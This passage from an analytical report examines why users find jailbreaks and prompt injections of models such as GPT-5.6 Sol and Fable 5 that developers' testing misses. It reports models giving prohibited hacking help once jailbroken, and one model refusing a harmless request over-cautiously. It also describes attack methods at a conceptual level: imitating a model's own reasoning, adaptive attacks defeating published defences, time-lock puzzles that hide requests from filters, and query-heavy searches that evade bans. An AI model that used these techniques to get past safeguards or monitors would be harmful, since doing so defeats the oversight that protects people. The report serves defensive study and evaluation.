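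The zeros should be read with caution because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which a determined person would use. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But experts at the AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 that got prohibited help with hacking on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before July, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that by early August someone had also found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

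The claims about Fable 5 are harder to judge. The security firm 0DIN keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and runs all of them on each new model. Eleven worked on Fable 5 on its first day, according to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*. This test is useful for showing how many old methods still work on a new model, but it doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. Anthropic's classifiers can still block the most dangerous material after a user has got the model to stop refusing.

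OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 41% that Sol did not refuse looks surprisingly high beside FAR.AI's zeros, probably because OpenAI measured how often the model itself refused, while FAR.AI's attacks also had to get past the classifiers around it.

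OpenAI also checks each new model against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes Astra as significantly more robust than Sol, including in longer exchanges. That claim rests on the company's own tests, which mostly contain attacks it already knew about or could generate. The tests are good evidence that an old jailbreak won't work again, but weaker evidence about new ones.

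### Who finds jailbreaks, and how good their evidence is

In the 2023 study, Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, and 79% of those had shared only one. But the users of 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for over 100 days, and the most active posted 36 prompts in 250 days, moving on to newer models as they came out.

Hobbyists jailbreak models for amusement, for reputation, or because they object to the restrictions. Pliny published the August 2025 jailbreak openly, although OpenAI was running a challenge for people who reported weaknesses privately. Dataconomy wrote that this probably affected Pliny's eligibility. Some hobbyists on Discord instead asked one another not to post prompts in public because they feared developers would notice, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

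A hobbyist's evidence is often a screenshot, which is easy to misread or fake. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reviewed the examples and concluded that some of the text hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information anyone could find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Security firms usually report more than a screenshot, such as how many attacks they tried or how many messages they needed. But frightening results also help them advertise, and 0DIN's page about its eleven jailbreaks promotes the company's scanner. This is a good reason to check how a firm defines success. It is only a weak reason to suspect lying, because a developer or a rival can often repeat the test.

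Academics and non-profits give the best public evidence. They publish their scoring rules and their failures, and they test what happens without a jailbreak, which hobbyists and firms seldom report. Their work is slower, so the developer has often replaced the model by the time a careful study is published. Organisations also don't always respond to their findings. Shen and colleagues sent theirs to five organisations, including OpenAI, and only one had acknowledged them when they submitted their paper.

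Experts at government institutes are more skilled at attacking models than ordinary users, and developers sometimes give them the list of forbidden requests, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. Their results show that a jailbreak exists, but not that a member of the public would have found it.

Criminals have the clearest motive to find jailbreaks and leave the least evidence, since anyone with a profitable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These second-hand accounts make it likely that criminals use jailbreaks, but they don't show how often, or how much the models' answers helped.

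How developers treat people who report jailbreaks also affects what the public hears. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work on jailbreaks, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any definite way for outsiders to report them. Both companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for privately reporting jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can forbid them from discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. Many jailbreakers prefer to publish on X instead.

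After the government's intervention, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement and can publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, but the company doesn't pay for reports. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says this is because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

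Gleave heads FAR.AI, and both authors would benefit from better terms for researchers, so they have a stake in their complaints. But some of the complaints are based on direct experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

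## The view that users win by numbers and variety

On this view, users find what testers missed because there are far more of them, they try different things, and they can tell one another what they find. They don't need to be cleverer than the testers. Mark Rosewater makes the argument briefly by comparing tens of millions of *Magic* players with a handful of staff, and a longer version depends on some simple probability.

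### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a chatbot gives a disastrous answer once in a million attempts on average. Testers who make 50,000 attempts have about a 5% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.999999^50,000), while users who make 100 million attempts should see it about 100 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, users make 100 million attempts in less than two and a half hours.

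Testers who see no failures in n attempts can use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the failure rate might still be. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, meaning that this method sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

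After 50,000 attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, 100 million user attempts would produce 6,000 failures. Testers would need three million attempts without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million, and users might still see 100 failures. Aircraft makers need far more testing than that because they have to rule out much rarer failures.

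These calculations assume that the testers' attempts resemble the users' attempts, which they often don't. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by testing on real conversations. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automatic grader then looked for answers that broke the rules. OpenAI used the results to forecast, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy, a rate so low that a test on 1,000 typical conversations would probably have found no violations.

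OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5 by comparing the forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual behavior. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for the rarest kinds of failure. This is good evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence about exploits, because the people in those conversations were talking to GPT-5.5 and could not look for the new model's weaknesses.

### A million rare bugs

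The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, described an extreme case in 2001. A large program has a million bugs, each so rare that a tester would need a billion hours on average to run into it. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer that runs the program. He has a day job and can spend only 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian has to keep him out. Brian has the program's source code, dozens of people with PhDs and the benefit of 10 million hours of testing a year. The calculation goes like this:

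1. With a million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours, a tester runs into some bug about every 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds about one a year.
2. At the same rate, Brian finds about 10,000 a year.
3. Those 10,000 are 1% of all the bugs, so the chance that they include Paddy's is about 1%.

Anderson mistakenly states that Brian would find 100,000 bugs in a year and have a 10% chance of finding any particular one. The paper's own assumptions give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which favors Paddy even more. At that rate, Brian would need about 69 years of testing for an even chance of finding a particular bug. Anderson adds that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would stop reading them.

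Paddy wins with one ten-thousandth of Brian's testing time. His advantage comes from the number of bugs, not the number of people looking for them. He needs to find only one bug, but Brian needs to find that same bug. A company could employ more testers than it has customers and still lose this way. If the product also has millions of users, the company faces many people in Paddy's position at once.

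Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, only 1% of the bugs might matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 helpers, or would have to swap discoveries with other attackers, but Brian would still be no more likely to have found the bug they used. Second, one repair might remove many bugs at once, as when programmers switch to a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. Third, the maker could shrink the part of the system that security depends on until testers can find every bug in it. That is hard to do with a chatbot, because users can type anything. For chatbots, the closest equivalent to a new compiler is probably a classifier that blocks a whole family of jailbreaks.

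The next year Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, explained why extra testing reduces failures so slowly. Testers find the most common bugs first. They will probably find a bug that appears every ten minutes in the first ten minutes or so, and after a million hours they will have found most of the bugs that appear more than once in a million hours. Under standard assumptions, the program's failure rate after testing is about K/t, where t is the time spent testing and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Each halving of the failure rate therefore requires doubling the total testing time.

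Anderson used the same formula to compare dozens of paid testers who can read the source code with tens of thousands of volunteers who can't. If bugs are 100 times harder to find without the code, 50,000 volunteers are still equivalent to 500 paid testers, and their testing soon exceeds everything the company did by itself.

### How the worst case grows with use

Some failures are also rare because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its "elicitation probability". Most tests send each query once and record whether the answer was harmful. In such a test, a query that works one time in a thousand and one that works one time in a billion will both nearly always appear harmless.

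Jones and colleagues estimated the probabilities themselves. In a batch of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is usually higher than in a batch of 100, since a bigger batch is likelier to contain an unusually effective query. They found that it rises in a fairly regular way. If the highest probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the exponent halves at each step:

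| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | How testers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Testers who stopped at 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answer. But some user would find a query that works one time in ten, and could repeat it until it worked. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Then −log Q(n) is roughly C/n^k, where the researchers fit the constants C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the table, k is about 0.3.

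To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the elicitation probabilities of between 100 and 1,000 queries, forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true figure. To save computing, they mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence.

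The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, they got within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best query would work more than half the time.

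These results make the numbers view less fatalistic than it usually is. If the worst case grows predictably, a developer can estimate what a billion queries will do without needing a billion users. However, Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so their method can account for the number of users but not their variety. They warn that real attackers adjust their queries to the model and that users take models into new settings.

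### Different people find different flaws

According to Anderson, testers know that after one person has tested a program until it looks very reliable, a second person may quickly find several bugs in it. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) had proposed a theory that would explain this. Each tester has slightly different skills and habits, and so puts the software in a slightly different environment, where different bugs show up.

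Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested the theory on 35 public bug bounties run through HackerOne, which manages them for other organisations. The number of bugs found in a programme rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs. If everyone had looked in the same places, the extra researchers would mostly have reported the same bugs as the others, and the total would have levelled off.

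Each individual researcher did run out of bugs to find. Rewards within a programme rose as a researcher found more bugs, but the chance of finding another fell faster, so it made sense to move to another programme. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well.

They also found that researchers made most of their discoveries within weeks of a programme's launch. On average, the rate of discovery was inversely proportional to the time since launch raised to the power 0.4, so the tenth week produced about 40% as many discoveries as the first. New programmes also drew researchers away from old ones. Similarly, when a company releases a new model, many people who enjoy breaking models probably try it in the same week, which would help explain why users so often find jailbreaks within hours.

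This evidence for variety is suggestive but not conclusive. A programme with many easy bugs or a famous name attracts more researchers, so causation may run in both directions. The data also come from paid rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If everyone counted found at least one bug, the number of finds is bound to rise with the number of people.

Some exploits are easier to explain by the variety of things users do than by the hours they spend. *World of Warcraft*'s testers would not have found the Corrupted Blood epidemic by fighting the monster for a thousand more hours, because the epidemic depended on players doing different things.

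### One find becomes everyone's

Sharing makes a small chance of discovery much more important. Suppose each of a million users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a certain exploit. About ten will find it, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000. If one of those ten posts a video of it, a million people can use the exploit instead of ten.

People also learn where to look from published attacks. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* gives the example of the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine customers' PINs. In some 20 years, few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. In 2003 Citibank got a court order to stop Anderson and two colleagues from reporting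 weaknesses in cash-machine systems that had come up at a trial. They had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

Jailbreaks that spread have to work fairly reliably, as the most effective DAN prompts did in 2023. If a user gets a harmful answer through a one-in-a-million accident, the next person to send the same prompt will almost certainly get a refusal, so the user can share the answer but not a method for getting it. A crowd therefore contributes mostly by finding the few prompts that are likely to work, which everyone else can then copy.

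### Exploits that were not rare

The arithmetic works for flaws that are rare and independent of one another, because different people should usually find different ones. But several *Magic* players noticed the Felidar Guardian combination within hours, and two security companies both broke GPT-5 by escalating gradually. When several people find the same flaw almost at once, it can't have been very hard to find, and a few more suitable testers might have caught it before release.

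Other exploits, such as the one that reprograms *Super Mario World*, were so obscure that large numbers of users missed them for years. Players needed shared notes and better tools to find them.

Anderson found a similar problem in operating systems. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as its free rival GNU/Linux. If reliability depended only on the amount of use, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but people reported about fifty security weaknesses a year in each. Anderson inferred that the two must differ in code quality or in how well people tested them.

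Hostile testers find more flaws. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by a product's maker were often much worse at finding them than the competitors and students who attacked the product after release. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky began encrypting the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the system. Sky would have struggled to hire testers that motivated, and a count of users doesn't measure motivation.

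Having many users also helps less when an attack needs a long run of successes. A single lucky answer was enough to make Darth Vader swear in *Fortnite*, but OpenAI says a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If a trick worked nine times in ten and one failure ended the attempt, a user would get through 100 exchanges only about once in 38,000 tries. This is why OpenAI worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about tricks for a single task. But if the user could retry each failed step, 100 successes would take only about 111 attempts. It therefore matters whether the developer notices the failures and closes the account.

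### Machines in place of users

If users found more exploits only because they spend more hours, developers could make up the difference with automated testing. Programs have been finding exploits by trial and error for years. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg described a program that had learned to play Q*bert, an arcade game from the early 1980s. They ran many slightly different versions of the program and built the next generation from those that scored best. One version finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random, until the platforms began to flash and it gained a huge number of points. The researchers didn't know why this happened, and apparently no human player had reported it.

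The game made this search easy because each attempt required few resources and produced a score. Developers who want to do the same with jailbreaks need one program to write prompts and another to judge how harmful the answers are, and both now exist. Jones and colleagues compared an expensive prompt-writing model with a cheaper one. In one case, ten times as many queries from the cheaper model did better, so more prompts can sometimes make up for lower-quality ones. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it had an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

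OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6, which it released on 9 July 2026, is the best-documented attempt to substitute computing power for large numbers of users. People had spent about 5,000 hours red teaming GPT-5. For GPT-5.6, the company used human testers again but also spent over 700,000 hours of processor time, equal to about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Some of the programs started with an attack and improved it step by step, and others learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks.

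OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of computer-security tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, but this one hardly did. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero. This result shows that the company had fixed this attack, but it gives little information about attacks that its programs hadn't found.

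Four private red-teaming organisations also had more than a month with the model. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations for danger and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed everything these teams found. It had worked with them on many earlier launches and valued that they didn't have to start from scratch. Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that OpenAI should also invite some people who have never tested its models, because they are more likely to try something new.

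The AI Security Institute had similar access and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It tested the safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs in between. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them, and didn't seem to make it less capable. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

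The institute had also developed a universal jailbreak of the previous model, GPT-5.5, in six hours, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

These results are evidence against the idea that only hours of testing matter. A few skilled people found in hours what 700,000 hours of computing had missed. The comparison somewhat understates the automated testing, because OpenAI was fixing the flaws it found, so people searching afterwards could find only what remained. But the results still support variety more than numbers, because, as in Anderson's example, a second kind of tester found flaws that extensive work by the first kind had not.

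The results don't show that ordinary users would have found the same jailbreaks within hours. A user who gets a refusal has to guess whether it came from the model or a classifier, and may lose the account after too many attempts. The institute's team could see which part of the system had stopped them. In its 2025 work with the institute, OpenAI had gone further and turned off some safeguards so that testers could probe the others separately. Access like this can save an expert from making thousands of attempts without knowing which safeguard blocked each one.

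Events after the release suggest that inside access speeds up the search for jailbreaks but may not be essential. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July using simple techniques, but someone had found one by early August. If that person had only a customer's access, about four weeks of public availability were enough to find one without inside access.

The results also don't show that automated search has reached its limit. The institute's own automated technique suggests that a well-designed search can succeed where a larger one fails. In August OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models, which gets better by practising against them. It is especially good at finding prompt injections that resemble what a person would write. OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September. Programs like GPT-Red learn from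 each failure what to try next, unlike the imaginary testers who make 50,000 independent attempts.

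## The view that users win because they act after the defence is fixed

In Ross Anderson's example, Paddy searches the British Army's software without knowing what Brian has already repaired. Real attackers often know more. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence after its release and changes the attack until it works.

On this view, more testing before release can't remove the users' advantage. If testers find a weakness and the developer repairs it, the repaired product is a new defence that nobody has attacked yet. The testers can attack that one too, but at some point the developer has to stop and release a version, and users can then choose their attacks to suit it.

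The comparison works only if every defence loses to some attack, as every hand in the game loses to another hand. Burglars gain nothing from years of studying a lock that nobody can pick. So anyone who holds this view needs a reason to think that the safeguards of language models always leave an opening.

### Two causes of weak refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, based on experiments with GPT-4 and an early version of Claude.

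"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of jailbreaks "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can word a request so that they conflict, for example by making a refusal break a harmless-looking instruction, and the model sometimes answers. The DAN prompts worked partly this way, because they included a long list of rules for playing the character.

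The second cause is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns language from a far wider range of text than developers use to teach it to refuse, so it can understand requests in forms that the refusal training never covered. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to about a third of harmful requests written in one standard computer encoding, compared with 3% in plain English. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, since GPT-3.5 was protected from this attack because it usually couldn't read the encoding.

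Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. For every request, at least one attack worked on each company's model. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests, and at least one of the three worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so these figures overstate how much useful help an attacker would have got.

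Claude resisted every attack that used role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless request in the same form. But other kinds of attack still worked, so this resistance did little to stop an attacker who could switch methods.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not remove either cause, and that developers would need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence of mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine several techniques.

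These causes explain why openings exist but not how hard they are to find. In 2023, a few combinations of simple techniques defeated the best models available, but in 2026 FAR.AI's much larger set produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Judging the speaker by style

Prompt injection has a related cause. Developers put hidden tags around each stretch of text to mark its source, such as the user, a web page or the model's own earlier reasoning. They train the model to obey some sources and treat others only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source largely from how the text sounds, often despite the tags.

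The researchers took harmful requests and added text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Standard attacks had succeeded at most 4% of the time against the six OpenAI models they tested, but this one succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Its success rate was lower against the GPT-5 models, at 17% to 52%. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones.

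Ye and colleagues then reworded the imitations to keep the argument but remove the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Since the argument was the same, most of the effect must have come from the style.

They also examined the internal activity of four models that anyone can download, using a simple classifier they trained to detect which source a model was treating a piece of text as coming from. When they put a user's words inside the tags for outside material, the models still mostly treated them as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make a model send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model treated the hidden instruction least like the user's words, and 70% of the time when it treated it most like them.

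This matters for the timing view because an adaptive attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets past a model that has only learned to recognise familiar ones. A model that reliably identified the source of a text could ignore orders from a web page in any wording. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly work by recognising familiar attacks. In a plain-language summary that Willison quoted, they predicted "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless this changes. They don't claim that it can't change, and the models whose internals they examined were of moderate size.

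### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks, so the attacker has no chance to adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team that retested them included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

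| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that check inputs or outputs | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

One defence that trained the model on known attacks let through 2% of those attacks in the original test, but 96% of the adaptive attacks.

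The attack on one of the hidden checks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program knew nothing about how the defence worked, and 95% when it knew everything. This is only a rough measure of how much inside knowledge helps, but in this case being able to keep trying mattered more than seeing the design.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked a range of models and defences and together beat all 40 challenges. On a subset that the researchers also gave to an automated search, the people succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. But the people succeeded as a group, so this result also supports the numbers view. The automated results are better evidence for the timing view, because no crowd was involved.

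The attackers had some advantages that a customer wouldn't have. The researchers didn't tightly limit computing power, and the automated attacks on filters had access to the filter's confidence scores. Most of the defences were also research prototypes, and a company's complete set of safeguards should be harder to beat. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters, which stop unskilled attackers, but found that stacking several didn't solve the problem.

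Other researchers have since found the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that even a useless defence can score well against fixed attacks. The paper's fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence.

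The newest models resist old attacks much better. When prompt injections that people devised in a large public contest were replayed on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, fewer than 1% succeeded, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also had teams of AI agents search for new attacks in 100 scenarios.

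Three older Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon and never succeeded within 150 attempts per scenario. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320. A developer who had tested Argon only with the older models would have seen no successful attacks.

These figures probably overstate the danger to Google's customers. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that normally surround the model. They also asked for harmless actions, which the model had less reason to refuse.

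### A theorem about filters

The experiments don't settle whether anyone could build a filter that stops every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model it protects can stop them all.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one kind, the solution is the result of squaring a number many times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The maker chooses n as the product of two secret primes, p and q, and can use them to take a shortcut. Squaring a number t times raises it to the power 2^t, and the maker can replace 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

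Suppose p is 7 and q is 11, so n is 77, and the puzzle is to square 2 ten times. The slow way takes ten steps, but the maker can reduce the power from 1,024 to 4 and calculate 2^4 = 16, which is the same answer. With very large primes and a very large t, the maker still finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do all the squarings.

The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, in a form that looks like random numbers.
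2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker supplies the locked request in their place, and the program produces an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The filter can't tell this prompt from a truly innocent one without solving the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

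The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to the model's internals. The second assumption is often realistic, since companies want filters to be cheap and fast.

The fourth step is the weak point. Ordinary chatbots are not built to recover random numbers from a prompt and look for puzzles in them, so Ball and colleagues had to design a model that does, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but a developer only needs a filter that protects its own. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore stronger than the theorem supports.

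Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed from outside, perhaps by a regulator, would have to work whatever the model was like inside. They also point out that weaknesses that look contrived sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical.

They proved a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. But the result applies only where harm is extremely hard to recognise. Harm is much easier to recognise in weapon instructions that a person can read and follow.

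The theorem also doesn't estimate how much work an attack on a real product would take. A jailbreak can exist and still take an expert a year to find. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), reports tests of two small public filters. Writing known jailbreaks in various codes raised the share that got past one filter from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The other filter let through 79% without any code, and most codes raised that somewhat. Both filters were far weaker than the best commercial ones.

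The attacker in the theorem's proof wins because the filter has too little computing power, not because the attacker acts second. The same attack gets past every fast filter, including ones that nobody has built yet, so the attacker doesn't need to adapt to the filter. The theorem is a mathematical version of Wei and colleagues' case for safety-capability parity, and it suggests that developers could do better by giving the filter more computing power or letting it inspect the model.

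### The developer's next move

Developers can repair a product after release, so the contest doesn't end when the attacker moves, as it does in rock, paper, scissors. Attackers can then study the repaired version. The view is strongest where repair is impossible, as it was for *Super Mario World*. A company also can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or see what they do with them.

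When a company runs the model itself, it can also watch people trying to break it. The AI Security Institute's automated attack beat both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, but it took 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* explains that the attack used accounts the companies had exempted from bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been closed long before the attack succeeded. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and both companies have added measures against this particular attack.

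Bans help less if an attack needs few attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. Stopping the attacker after ten attempts would have prevented nearly half of the successes.

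It is also less clear whom to ban for prompt injection. The malicious text reaches the model through the victim's account, so closing that account would punish the victim. The company can catch the attacker only if they practise on its service first.

Developers can also attack their own models before release and use the results to strengthen them. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its attacking model to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. The attacking model had been trained less on long conversations and on jailbreaks for forbidden content, however, and outside experts still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, so this method hasn't removed the need for outside experts. But a developer often has a better model to attack with than the public does, at least until competitors catch up.

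Some defences work without recognising an attack. For example, a company can write a fixed rule, outside the model, that its email assistant may never send money to a new account. A hidden instruction may cause the model to try, but the rule will block the payment. Narisetty and colleagues tested a system of such rules on a small model. The rules cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, so this is weak evidence.

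*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test in which an attacking program tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that puts the leak rate below 1 in 5,000, but only for attackers like the one in the test.

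Fixed rules work when a developer can state exactly what must not happen, such as revealing a password. Nobody has managed to define help with a biological weapon as exactly, so developers have to rely on training and classifiers there, and adaptive attackers keep much of their advantage. More testing can still help, because testers who adapt to the defence can find many of the weaknesses before attackers do. Each weakness the developer removes forces an attacker to make more attempts, which the developer may notice.

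## The view that the gap reflects how much developers invest

FAR.AI's researchers found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for about $58 each, without needing many users or the chance to adapt to the model's defences. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, could have run much the same search before release at about the same cost.

Cases like this are the best evidence for a third explanation, that users get ahead of testers mainly where developers have spent little on finding and fixing exploits. People who hold this view can accept that no model is unbreakable, but they think a more determined developer would have removed most of the exploits that users find.

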